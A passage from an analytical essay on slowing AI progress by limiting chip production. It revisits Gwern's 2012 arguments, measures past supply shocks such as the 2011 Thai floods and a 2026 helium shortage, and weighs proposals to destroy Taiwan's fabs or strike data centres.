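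Gwern conceded much of this in the essay, at least about China. Gwern wrote that the Chinese government's main task is economic growth, that large companies there could defend themselves against regulation, and that officials tend to see international agreements as rigged against China, which feels entitled to develop as the West did. Gwern expected some of these attitudes to soften by 2040 but still thought Chinese consent a remote possibility. That consent would eventually be needed, because the architect of China's Loongson processor expected to match Intel by about 2031. In 2026, TSMC, Samsung and Intel still have the most advanced processes, although China's SMIC has become the third-largest foundry.

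Gwern predicted "with ~100% confidence" that no state would ever make a conventional military attack on fabs to delay AI. The prediction drew on a precedent from the late 1940s, when only the United States had the bomb and some people urged it to attack the Soviet Union, or issue an ultimatum, before Stalin had one too. The government did neither, although the danger was plain, the American advantage was temporary, and the case for acting was much stronger than the case for attacking fabs. When a reader in the Hacker News thread called it crazy to think that governments would sacrifice part of their economy over a speculative risk, Gwern agreed.

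The prediction has held so far, but one precedent is too little evidence for that much confidence. States have attacked factories and reactors to delay a rival's technology. Gwern quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's observation that an Israeli air strike has occasionally persuaded a country to drop its nuclear programme. The victims were weaker countries that could not retaliate in kind, whereas an attack on leading-edge fabs would hit the United States or its close partners. Such an attack is therefore very unlikely but still conceivable, and other writers have since proposed strikes on data centres.

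### Markets and other dangers

Several commenters thought the market would undo any damage. If fabs disappeared, chip prices would rise, the remaining fabs would produce more, people would cut frivolous uses, and investors would build new plants with the threat in mind. One pointed out that a company's size doesn't show whether the industry can recover, because a loss might bankrupt one firm, but others will build as long as they expect a good return.

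Gwern doubted that a foundry company could survive losing one or two fabs. TSMC's revenue in 2010 was $14 billion, not much more than the price of a new fab. That doubt looks mistaken now, since TSMC's capital budget for 2026 would pay for about three fabs at $20 billion each. Gwern also argued that markets do not recover quickly from disruptions, citing past accidents, especially the 2011 floods in Thailand, after which hard disk prices did not return to their old trend.

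Another commenter argued that fabs are cheap relative to what customers would pay for chips if they had no alternative. Gwern replied that a tenfold rise in processor prices would be catastrophic for the large technology companies, and that Intel could not charge much more than $1,000 even for its best processors. Customers have since shown they will pay far more. AI accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, and spending on them and on data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year. Companies would therefore spend enormous sums to rebuild after a shortage. The money would not help much in the first few years, but it would make a permanent halt very hard to sustain without continued government action.

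A commenter pointed out that cheap computing also protects people, through better drugs against epidemics and more efficient use of scarce resources, and doubted that anyone could hold back computing without holding back much of science. Gwern accepted that the policy would affect other dangers but thought it could increase or reduce them, since cheap computing might also help a bioterrorist. If researchers had to share a few supervised supercomputers, a rogue researcher would find it harder to work unnoticed. Gwern still described the lost economic growth as a horrific cost and left open whether anyone should want the policy.

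### The premises since 2012

Hardware has turned out to matter a great deal for AI designed from scratch, which Gwern thought might need little of it. In the worked example in the previous section, new chips supply about 45% of the growth in effective compute, and all of it goes to this kind of AI. Brain emulation has fallen behind. The American supercomputer Frontier reached 10^18 operations a second in 2022, the low end of Gwern's range, but nobody has emulated a human brain. A reader in the Hacker News thread had warned that scanning a brain is a separate problem from simulating one. Restricting fabs today would slow AI designed from scratch, which Gwern's plan would have allowed to come first.

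Moore's law is also no longer the right thing to slow. The computing power of the world's AI chips is growing by about 1.3 doublings a year. If chips doubled in power every two years, that would account for only 0.5 doublings a year, so more than half of the growth must come from making and buying more chips. Limiting the number of chips would address that part of the growth, unlike the ban on faster chips that Berglas wanted. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) instead called for hard limits on the computation that anyone may use to train or run a neural network.

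Gwern's claims about concentration have proved the most accurate. The number of manufacturers at the newest node has fallen from five to three, and economies of scale worked as the essay describes. In 2017 the head of GlobalFoundries estimated that a fab for the next node would cost $10 billion to $12 billion, and a year later the company stopped trying to build one. Costs have risen more slowly than Gwern feared. A later note in *Slowing Moore's Law* gives a cost of more than $32 billion for a plant planned for 2028. The economic end of Moore's law, which some of Gwern's sources expected between 2014 and 2025, has also not happened.

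Gwern was wrong to expect that hardly anyone would worry about AI until a system had proved harmful. The heads of AI labs now publicly discuss slowing down, and Amodei has delayed a training run. Wider concern makes it easier for governments to consider limits on chips. It also means more people hold extreme estimates of the danger, so the unilateralist's curse is a more practical worry than in 2012.

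## What accidents and supply shocks did to chip output

No government has destroyed chip factories to slow AI, but fires, floods, earthquakes and wars have interrupted the electronics industry often enough to suggest how quickly output recovers. Gwern used a few of these events to argue that small losses have large and lasting effects. The later events are a harder test of that claim.

The table compares seven cases. The figures for 1993 and 2011 come from press and company reports that *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes.

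| Event | Supply lost | Prices | Recovery | Return to the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at a Sumitomo resin plant, Japan, 1993 | 60% to over 90% of a resin for packaging memory chips | Spot price of memory rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte in four weeks | Substitutes within a week, repairs in over four months | Memory prices flat until about 1997, partly for other reasons |
| Earthquake, Taiwan, 1999 | Most of Taiwan's chip output for several days | Spot price of memory jumped | A few weeks | Yes |
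| Floods, Thailand, 2011 | Up to a quarter of the world's hard drive capacity | Cost per gigabyte rose by up to half | 11 months for shipments, two years for prices | No |
| Fire at a Renesas fab, Japan, 2021 | One line of a company with about 30% of the market for car microcontrollers | Hard to separate from an existing shortage | Just over three months | Yes |
| Earthquake, Taiwan, 2024 | Losses under 1% of TSMC's quarterly revenue | None visible | Days | Yes |
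| Earthquake, Taiwan, 2025 | Losses under 1% of TSMC's quarterly revenue | None visible | Days to weeks | Yes |
| War with Iran, 2026 | About 30% of the world's helium | Spot price of helium doubled | Helium still short in November | Chip sales kept growing |

### A resin fire and a nervous market

On July 4, 1993, an explosion and fire shut down a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan. The plant made most of the world's supply of an epoxy resin used in nearly every package of DRAM, a computer's working memory. Speculators rushed to buy memory chips, and the spot price (the price for immediate delivery) more than doubled in four weeks. An analyst expected big manufacturers with long-term contracts to add about $30 to the price of a computer, while small ones would have to add $100 to $150.

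The industry found plenty of alternative resins within a week, but the memory shortage lasted until the end of 1995, longer than any before it. Jim Handy, an industry analyst, attributes its length to other causes and notes that a mild shortage had already begun before the fire. The price jump therefore reflects buyers' nervousness more than lost chip output.

### The 2011 floods and the price of hard drives

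The Thai floods are the best-measured case. In October 2011 they hit a region with about a quarter of the world's capacity to make hard drives. Western Digital restarted one flooded plant in December and expected to reopen others by March 2012. Shipments did not recover until September 2012.

Prices took twice as long to recover. Backblaze, a backup company that buys drives in bulk, paid 4 cents per gigabyte in September 2011 and as much as 6 cents during the shortage. It did not pay 4 cents again until September 2013, although industry commentators had predicted a recovery within three months to a year.

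Even that understates the loss, because prices had been falling before the floods. Backblaze's cost per gigabyte fell 45% between January 2009 and January 2011. At that rate it would have reached about 2.2 cents by September 2013, so the actual price was about 80% above the old trend. The decline later slowed to 26% between January 2015 and January 2017. Gwern had assumed a steeper trend, with prices halving every year, and predicted that a dollar would buy 79 gigabytes by August 2014 if the industry resumed that pace without making up lost ground, but a dollar bought 33.

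The floods probably explain the first two years better than the slow decline in prices afterwards. The two largest manufacturers were absorbing big acquisitions at the time, and customers were moving from PCs to tablets. Mergers also left only three makers, which had less reason to undercut each other. Backblaze and Gwern suggest these explanations themselves, and price data alone cannot separate their effects from those of the floods. Still, the case is evidence against the assumption that research continues during a stoppage and lets an industry return immediately to its old trend.

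### Fabs that stopped and restarted

Accidents at chip fabs have usually left the building and most of the machines usable. In March 2021 a fire damaged a production line at a Renesas fab in Naka, Japan. Renesas made about 30% of the world's microcontrollers for cars, the small processors that control systems such as engines and brakes. The line restarted after about four weeks and returned to its old output after just over three months. Carmakers were already so short of chips that it is hard to say how much the fire added to their losses.

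Taiwan's recent earthquakes have done the chip industry far less damage than the one in September 1999, which stopped most of the island's fabs for several days. Memory prices jumped, but most fabs were running near capacity again within a few weeks. After the earthquake of April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its machines working within ten hours. The company estimated its losses at about NT$3 billion from that earthquake and about NT$5.3 billion from the one in January 2025, which spoiled more wafers. Each loss was well under 1% of TSMC's revenue for the quarter. TSMC still shipped 15.0 million wafers in 2025, 16% more than in 2024, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026).

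A short interruption can reduce a fab's output by more than the lost time alone would. In December 2010, a two-day interruption at a Toshiba flash-memory fab took up about 2% of the quarter but reduced the fab's output for that quarter by 20%, and world flash-memory output by an estimated 7.5%. The extra loss was presumably half-finished wafers. A fab loses those only once, however, and can soon produce as much as before if its machines and staff are intact.

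### The helium shock of 2026

In 2026 the chip industry lost supplies of helium, which every leading-edge fab needs. Fabs blow helium across the back of each wafer to carry heat away during etching, and they have no practical substitute. Helium is a by-product of natural gas production, and Qatar supplied about 30% of the world's total.

*Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026) reports that Qatar's state gas company stopped production on March 2 because of Iranian drone attacks. The company said that damage from further strikes on March 18 and 19 would take years to repair and would reduce its annual helium exports by 14%. That reduction is only about 4% of world supply. Most of the shortage came from the halt in production and Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz, both of which could end long before the repairs are finished.

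Taiwan seemed badly exposed because it had bought nearly 88% of its helium imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). South Korea, home to Samsung and SK hynix, relied on Qatar for about 65%.

The forecasts Chan collected in March differed mainly on whether the helium shortage would become a chip shortage. Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, expected the shortage to start within a few weeks, once the containers on their way to Asia had arrived. He thought the first months would be the worst, while suppliers rearranged their shipping. Jong-hwan Lee, a professor of semiconductor devices, thought Samsung and SK hynix probably had several months of stock, but warned that losing even a few materials could destabilise the whole manufacturing process. The ratings agency Fitch called South Korea particularly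 vulnerable.

The more hopeful forecasts were based on how the helium market works. Kornbluth said that in a shortage, suppliers serve critical users such as chipmakers and hospitals first. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, pointed out that helium is a small part of a chip's cost, so fabs would pay much more for it if they had to. TSMC expected no significant impact, and SK hynix said there was "almost no chance" that it would suffer.

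Helium supply stayed tight, as the pessimists expected. Russia imposed export controls in April. In June, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, warned that helium could hold back AI chips (Zafar, 2026, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*). Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, Nippon Sanso, announced price increases averaging more than 30% from July (DIGITIMES, 2026, *China moves to build helium reserve*). China then temporarily banned helium exports on July 10, which Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, reads as a sign that the government expected a long disruption.

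Asian chipmakers found another helium supplier in about four months. By mid-July, the United States had become the main source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). As of the end of that month, chipmakers in all three places had avoided broad disruptions to production but had exchanged one dominant supplier for another, according to *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026).

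The American government designated helium a critical material on October 23, two years after it finished selling its own helium reserve. According to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026), the designation makes more federal financing available to producers and commits the government to watching the market more closely.

Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported that about 30% of the world's helium supply was still missing in November. A chemist interviewed for the article had not heard of any company shutting a plant. The clearest sign of strain was at Polar Semiconductor, a much smaller chipmaker in Minnesota, which said one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries.

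### Chip sales and output during the shortage

The three companies most important to AI chips had record results in the third quarter of 2026, the fifth to seventh months of the shortage.

| Company and measure | Forecast | Result | Growth over a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, revenue | $44.6–45.8 billion | $46.7 billion | 41% |
| Samsung, operating profit | about 105.7 trillion won | 107.4 trillion won | 783% |
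| SK hynix, revenue | 98.2 trillion won | 104.6 trillion won | 328% |

The TSMC forecast is the company's own, from July (TSMC, 2026), and the company's result comes from *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026). The Samsung figures are from *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (Xinhua, 2026). *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) compares SK hynix's result with brokers' forecasts.

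Everyone making these forecasts already knew about the shortage, so beating them is weak evidence that helium did no harm. TSMC's full-year forecasts are a better test. TSMC originally expected revenue to grow by around 30% in 2026. In April, during the first weeks of the shortage, it raised its forecast to over 30%, or revenue of about $158 billion, while warning that some gases and chemicals would cost more (Tom's Hardware, 2026). If TSMC meets its fourth-quarter forecast, its revenue for the year will be $175 billion to $177 billion, up about 45%.

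TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told analysts in April that the company had several suppliers in different regions and a safety stock, according to Business Recorder's *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026). Monthly sales also show no sign of a later supply shortage. They dipped from NT$415 billion in March to NT$411 billion in April, then rose every month to NT$515 billion in August, according to TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026). Gross margin fell from 67.7% in the second quarter to 66.4% in the third, but Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes this to the new 2-nanometre process.

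Revenue is an imperfect measure of output, especially for memory. SK hynix earned more than four times as much as a year earlier, largely because prices rose (Telecompaper, *SK Hynix posts record operating profit on AI demand*, 2026). Samsung's memory revenue rose 427%, and prices rose for every use (박, *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*, 2026). When prices rise this much, a company could lose some production and still report record results. But both companies sold more HBM4, so a large hidden loss in production of memory for AI accelerators is unlikely.

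TrendForce (2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that TSMC was starting nearly 150,000 3-nanometre wafers a month in the first half of the year and could reach 180,000 by early in the fourth quarter, two to three months sooner than the market expected. The newspaper's sources are unnamed, but if they are right, TSMC was expanding ahead of schedule while its main source of helium was shut.

### Stocks, substitutes and spare capacity

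Helium keeps for only five to seven weeks in the containers that carry it overseas, so in 2026 chipmakers relied on the stocks that their fabs and suppliers already held. Those stocks lasted until deliveries from new sources arrived. For AI developers, the closest equivalent is the three to six months' worth of chips that chipmakers have sold but data centres have not yet switched on.

Whether stocks last long enough depends on the alternatives. In 1993 chipmakers could switch to a different resin. In 2026 they had no substitute for helium, but they could replace Qatari helium with American helium, which works just as well. The world also still had 70% of its usual helium supply, and chipmakers could outbid most other users. A processor designed for one foundry's process is much harder to replace. Wei estimates that moving a product to another foundry takes five years, about 15 times as long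 as Asia's fabs took to switch to American helium.

If a large fab supplying AI chips stopped production, other manufacturers could replace little of its output, because wafers, packaging and memory are already scarce. SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030.

Recovery time depends mostly on whether the factory survives. A fab that runs out of an input can restart when deliveries resume. After the recent earthquakes, fabs needed days or weeks to check and repair machines and replace spoiled wafers. Renesas, which had to replace burnt equipment, needed three months to recover, and the flooded hard drive industry needed 11. Building a new fab and bringing it to full output takes three to five years.

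### What losses of this size would do to AI

At the growth rates used earlier (2.5-fold a year for the stock of AI chips and 3-fold for algorithms), if the supply of AI accelerators fell by a quarter for 11 months, as hard drive supply did at worst, AI would be roughly four weeks behind at the end. If all production stopped for three months, the time Renesas needed, the setback would be roughly six weeks.

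These delays would shrink if the factories then returned to their planned output. Because the stock of AI chips would keep growing, the missing chips would be a much smaller share of it a year after a three-month stop, and AI would be only about two weeks behind. A lasting slowdown in growth would delay AI more. After 2011, hard drive prices fell at about half their former pace. If the stock of AI chips similarly took twice as long to double, AI would fall more than five months behind over two years, even without an initial stop.

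### How far accidents resemble deliberate destruction

Deliberate destruction could do far more damage than any of these accidents. Each accident struck one site, region or input, and equipment makers and engineers elsewhere could still help. Owners and governments both wanted the plants running again. A state that attacked fabs to slow AI could hit several at once and threaten to attack again, which would discourage investors from rebuilding. A wider war could also stop the suppliers that repairs depend on. No accident has yet destroyed a leading-edge fab, so there is no direct evidence of how long the industry would take to replace one, let alone several.

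In other ways the accidents may exaggerate the effect. The fires of 1993 and 2021 hit markets where supply was already short, and panic buying made the 1993 fire look worse than it was. People also write more about accidents with dramatic results, so a list of famous cases leaves out many stoppages that customers never noticed.

AI developers would also be among the first to get whatever chips remained, much as chipmakers were with helium, because they pay more than almost anyone else. Foundries could shift some production from phones to AI accelerators, but that would offset only a limited loss. Smartphones bring in 21% of TSMC's revenue, so if TSMC lost much more than a fifth of its capacity, AI chips would probably run short even if it stopped making phone processors.

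## Proposals to destroy Taiwan's chip factories if China invades

Most public discussion of destroying leading-edge fabs has been about Taiwan, which China claims and has threatened to take by force. Some American writers and politicians have raised the idea that Taiwan or the United States should promise to destroy TSMC's factories if China invades. The aim would be to deter an invasion or keep the factories out of Chinese hands, not to slow AI, but destroying them would also cut off most of the world's supply of new AI chips.

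### The Broken Nest plan

McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, made the best-known case for threatening to destroy Taiwan's chip factories if China invades. Writing in the journal of the US Army War College, they argued that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States fought to defend it. A Chinese analyst with naval connections had told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. If that is roughly right, the United States can no longer count on persuading China that an invasion would fail (deterrence by denial). McKinney and Harris proposed persuading China that even a successful invasion would leave it worse off (deterrence by punishment).

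TSMC was China's most important chip supplier, and only 6% of the chips China used in 2020 were made in China. McKinney and Harris argued that losing TSMC's fabs would stop Chinese high-tech industry during a huge war effort, and that the economic damage would last for years after the fighting. That would be dangerous for a Communist Party that bases its right to rule on stability and economic growth. They also wanted Taiwan to threaten chip factories on the mainland and prepare for guerrilla resistance. Under their plan, the United States would prepare sanctions and might hint that it would let Japan, South Korea and Australia build nuclear weapons. It would also assure China that it did not support Taiwanese independence, so that China could put off an invasion without fearing it would lose Taiwan for good.

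The threat would deter China only if China believed it, and China has reason to doubt it. Taiwan would be destroying its most valuable industry while losing a war, when its people would most need the income. To make the threat more credible, McKinney and Harris suggested an automatic mechanism that would destroy the factories once an invasion was confirmed, public commitments by Taiwan's leaders, and plans to give the industry's engineers refuge abroad. They cited Sweden, which threatened to wreck its iron mines if Nazi Germany invaded. Germany never invaded, but it could buy Swedish ore for most of the war, so the threat may not have been what deterred it.

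In the version of the idea that later became famous, the United States destroys the factories. That would undermine the original plan, which depends on the United States doing nothing that China would see as an act of war. It would also be an act of war against Taiwan, as Hioe (2023) points out. The United States might find the threat easier to carry out than Taiwan would, but McKinney and Harris wanted to keep the United States out of the fighting.

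### What the threat adds to the cost of a war

Eric Chan of the US Air Force replied in the same journal that the threat would add too little to the losses China already faced. Roger Cliff, a researcher at the Army War College, largely agreed on this point in a podcast, also called *Broken Nest* (2022). China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year, nearly 5% of its economy, and a war would probably end them. Cliff thought the loss of the Taiwanese and Chinese chip industries would be minor by comparison.

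Later modelling suggests that the chips matter more than Cliff thought. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a year-long blockade of Taiwan would cut China's GDP by 8.9%, largely because of lost chips, and that a war with the United States would cut it by 11%. But the threat to destroy the fabs adds less than these figures suggest, because China would lose the chips anyway. In Bloomberg's war scenario, stray missiles, power cuts or engineers staying at home could stop the fabs without anyone ordering their destruction. Deliberate destruction would mainly make the recovery longer.

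Chinese leaders may also care about Taiwan for reasons that have little to do with money. Cliff argued that unification would be almost entirely symbolic, since China already trades freely with the island, and that leaders who feared losing Taiwan forever would accept nearly any losses to prevent it. McKinney and Harris conceded that China might one day invade regardless of the consequences, but noted that it had tolerated the status quo in the past. Cliff still saw some value in their plan, because anything that increases the harm China would suffer from invading helps a little, but he would not rely on it alone.

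McKinney and Harris later placed more emphasis on making an invasion fail. In a 2024 interview, ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion*, McKinney recommended drones, mines, mobile missiles and a properly trained reserve. Taiwan has more than a million former conscripts, and McKinney said turning them into such a reserve would make a successful invasion impossible.

### Whether China could run captured fabs

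The other purpose of destroying the fabs would be to keep China from using them. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, compared the idea to Britain's sinking of the French fleet in 1940, after France surrendered to Germany. The comparison appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, which makes the fullest case against the threat.

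Seizing a fab would not be enough to keep it running, because fabs need constant help from their suppliers. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that the United States could make the fabs useless to China by barring American companies from servicing them. Without American machinery and support, China could not maintain the existing equipment, let alone keep up with competitors. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, made much the same point in 2022. In a warning quoted in van Gerven's *TSMC chairman*, he said that the fabs depend on a "real-time connection with the outside world" for materials, spare parts and software support, and that anyone who seized them would find them inoperable.

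In October 2022, Bloomberg reported that the White House had a contingency plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its plants. Chen Ming-tong, the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, denied that such plans were being made. He said the United States had no need to destroy anything, because foreign suppliers could stop production by withholding parts and machines. Even if China owned TSMC, "this golden hen will not be able to lay a golden egg," Chen said, according to Taiwan News. In 2024, Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the two companies could disable the most advanced machines remotely.

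The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* also recommends a chip embargo instead of destroying the factories. It adds that Taiwan's armed forces need advanced chips for their missiles, so destroying TSMC during a war would weaken the island's defence.

These arguments are convincing about production in the first few years but weaker in the long run, because governments can lift an embargo. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay, suggests that the United States might loosen its export controls, or even give China access to TSMC's technology, as part of a settlement. Destroying the fabs would rule out some such bargains. It would not destroy the engineers' knowledge, although China probably could not win their cooperation after a war, according to the essay.

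### The harm to an ally

The threat also damages relations with the Taiwanese, whom it is supposed to protect. In May 2023 Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, told a conference that one idea for deterrence was to warn China that the United States would blow up TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. He added that this was an example and not necessarily the best strategy, and that the Taiwanese did not like it. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon policy chief on the same panel, called it a terrible idea. Moulton answered that American policymakers were debating such things.

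Chinese social media accounts then circulated a clip of the remark, and some Taiwanese outlets presented it as evidence that many Americans wanted to bomb TSMC, according to the Taipei Times' *Edited video contorts US official's TSMC comments* (2023). Taiwan's foreign minister, Joseph Wu, blamed Chinese "cognitive warfare" for the reports. The defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said that the armed forces would not tolerate anyone destroying a facility in Taiwan, Taiwan News reported.

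Chinese officials had been using the idea for months by then. In March 2023 the foreign minister, Qin Gang, accused the United States of secretly drawing up a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that such talk helps China persuade the Taiwanese that Americans see them as pawns, and weakens their will to resist an invasion. That is a serious objection to a plan that also relies on Taiwanese civilians to fight a guerrilla war.

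### Estimates of the economic cost

No published estimate isolates the cost of losing Taiwan's fabs in peacetime. The closest estimates are for a blockade in which trade stops but the United States and China do not fight.

| Estimate | Event | What it measures | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flournoy, 2023 | Destruction of TSMC | Hit to the world economy | $2 trillion |
| Rhodium Group, 2022 data | Blockade of Taiwan | Trade, investment and company revenue at risk | Well over $2 trillion |
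| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | Blockade of Taiwan | Lost GDP | 5.3% of world GDP, or about $5.9 trillion |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | War between the United States and China | Lost GDP | 9.6% of world GDP, or $10.6 trillion |

The research firm Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* describes its figure as a minimum. The figure includes $1.6 trillion of annual revenue at companies that use Taiwanese chips, on the simple assumption that an industry loses revenue in proportion to the share of its chips made by TSMC. It leaves out sanctions, military action and the effects on downstream businesses such as delivery and online shopping. Because the figure measures activity at risk instead of lost GDP, the gap between the Rhodium and Bloomberg estimates does not mean that the danger has more than doubled. Bloomberg Economics' estimate for a war has barely changed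 since January 2024, when it was roughly $10 trillion.

Bloomberg's blockade estimate depends heavily on the assumption that manufacturers cannot work around missing chips. Output therefore falls as much as chip supply does, by 60% for smartphones and other advanced electronics and by 30% for cars and home electronics. Stockpiles would reduce the loss. But a factory may stop completely because it lacks one part, and if every industry that uses chips stopped during a war, the loss would exceed 15% of world GDP. The blockade estimate also includes the cost of new tariffs between China and the United States and its allies, though lost chips account for most of the total.

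The cost is more than 30 times TSMC's expected revenue for 2026, because the chips are a small but necessary part of much more expensive products. America's allies would be among the hardest hit. In Bloomberg's war scenario, GDP falls by 23% in South Korea and 14.7% in Japan, compared with 6.6% in the United States. For Taiwan, Bloomberg assumes a loss of 40%, based on other modern wars.

### What the loss would do to AI

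Suppose Taiwan's output disappeared and fabs elsewhere could supply a tenth of the AI chips the world would otherwise have received. By the earlier calculation, AI would be about 5 months behind after one year and 8 months after two. A war might also stop deliveries of memory from South Korea, which would bring the supply of AI chips closer to a complete halt and the delay after two years closer to 11 months.

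The condition of the fabs matters most after the fighting ends. Bloomberg expects that if the fabs survived a blockade intact, exports might restart within months of the blockade ending. Replacing destroyed fabs takes three to five years. If the supply of new AI chips stopped for four years, the delay would be about 22 months, or 25 allowing for old chips wearing out. Both figures assume the stock of chips would otherwise have kept growing at its recent pace. Forecasts of the recovery vary widely. The online essay on Taiwan cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that the world's production of processors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

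Judged only as a way to slow AI, a year-long blockade of Taiwan would be very poor value. It would cost the world about $5.9 trillion and delay AI by about 5 months, and some of that delay would disappear once the fabs resumed their planned output.

Writers disagree about which side would gain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that an invasion would hurt Western AI much more than China's, because the West relies on Taiwan while China is building up its own production. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, instead expects China to struggle without foreign technology, while the United States, Europe, South Korea and Japan speed up their own chip projects and perhaps emerge stronger. The online essay reaches no firm conclusion, because China also gets much of its computing power from Taiwanese chips and would probably lose access to American ones.

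The answer depends on what share of its new AI chips China makes at home, and whether it could keep making them during a war. The table applies the earlier growth rates to each country for a two-year loss. The shares are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer can change.

| Case | New chips lost, United States | New chips lost, China | Delay, United States | Delay, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
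| China's fabs keep running | 90% | 50% | 8 months | 3 months |
| China's fabs run short of foreign parts and materials | 90% | 90% | 8 months | 8 months |
| China's fabs run short, and Arizona produces more | 75% | 90% | 6 months | 8 months |

In the first case, China gains about five months on the United States. That could be enough to close the gap between their best models, which *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) puts at only a few months. In the last case, the United States gains two or three months.

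The United States would still have more chips for some time, because it has a much larger installed stock. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that it would keep its lead in large AI computing systems for at least another six years, assuming it continued to control access to advanced chips. In the first case, if the United States began with five times as much computing power as China, it would have about twice as much after two years and nearly the same amount after four. A short interruption would therefore favour the United States more than a long one, and destroying the fabs would make a long one much more likely.

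This creates a problem for the Broken Nest plan that the paper did not discuss in 2021, before the United States imposed its broad controls on chip sales to China. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that China has less reason to protect Taiwan's fabs now that it cannot freely buy their best chips. If Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to gain a decisive lead in AI, they might even want the fabs to stop production, and destroying them would then partly serve China's aims. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick still expect politics to matter more than AI in any decision to invade, and they note that Chinese leaders may not share Silicon Valley's expectations about the technology.

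### Arizona and the debate in 2026

Neither the United States nor Taiwan has publicly adopted the threat. According to the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒's *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* (2026), O'Brien has since said three times that only the Chinese Communist Party would destroy TSMC. Before becoming the Pentagon's policy chief in 2025, Elbridge Colby repeatedly and publicly argued for disabling or destroying the company's plants if China invaded. Taiwan's economy ministry has repeated that in a war, shortages of foreign materials and unstable power would soon paralyse the fabs anyway.

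American leaders have lately said less about Taiwan. In a mid-2026 speech, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, did not mention the island and spoke of a "genuinely stable equilibrium" with China, according to Strategic Analysis' *What a Taiwan war would mean*. In August, a Beijing-linked social media account responded to the talk of destroying TSMC with a plan for the company after unification, 愛傳媒 reports. Under the plan, TSMC would keep control of its own business and gain closer access to the mainland market. The plan did not explain how TSMC would keep getting foreign machines and parts.

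Production in Arizona has not yet changed the argument much. Dies made there still have to leave the state for TSMC's advanced packaging, and in a war over Taiwan there might be nowhere to package them. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick did not expect the United States to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030, and TSMC's current schedule for its Arizona packaging plant and its 2-nanometre fab fits that forecast. Other American projects will not be ready sooner. An analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) thought Elon Musk's planned chip complex in Texas would take five to ten years.

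By about 2030, losing Taiwan's chips could do substantially less damage, at least to some industries. Bloomberg estimates that it would put 1.9 million German cars at risk in 2026 but about 1 million in 2030, as advanced production grows in the United States and Europe. For AI, the table above shows a gain of only about two months.

More production in Arizona would also reduce what China could gain by cutting off Taiwan's exports. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think this could tempt China to act before the new fabs are ready. The United States would lose less if TSMC's plants in Taiwan were destroyed, so a US threat to destroy them might become more believable, but the United States would also have less economic reason to defend the island.

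## Attacks on data centres and AI laboratories compared with attacks on fabs

A state could do more to slow AI everywhere for years by stopping the fabs than by attacking AI projects, though it would do far more harm to everyone else. Stopping the fabs would do almost nothing to halt one rival's project within weeks, because the rival already has its chips. The best-known proposals for using force against AI aim to stop one rival's project quickly, so they concern data centres.

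### Yudkowsky's treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky had been warning about superhuman AI for two decades when Time magazine published his article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* in March 2023 (Yudkowsky, 2023). He called on governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips and every large training run. He wanted a limit on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system, with no exceptions for governments or armies. The limit would fall over the years as algorithms improved, and governments would track every AI chip sold.

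*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* argues that if a country outside the agreement builds a large cluster, the member countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". It also argues that nuclear powers in the alliance should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that is necessary to prevent large training runs.

Yudkowsky proposed a treaty backed by force, which a country could avoid by not building the cluster, though people often remember the proposal as a call to bomb data centres. He has repeatedly rejected violence by individuals, partly because it would not work. A lone attacker might stop one company, but the others would carry on, and only states can stop all of them.

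Enforcement would get harder as algorithms improved, because inspectors would have to find smaller clusters. Closing the fabs would stop the number of possible hidden clusters from growing, but it would not remove the problem, because tens of millions of chips already exist.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

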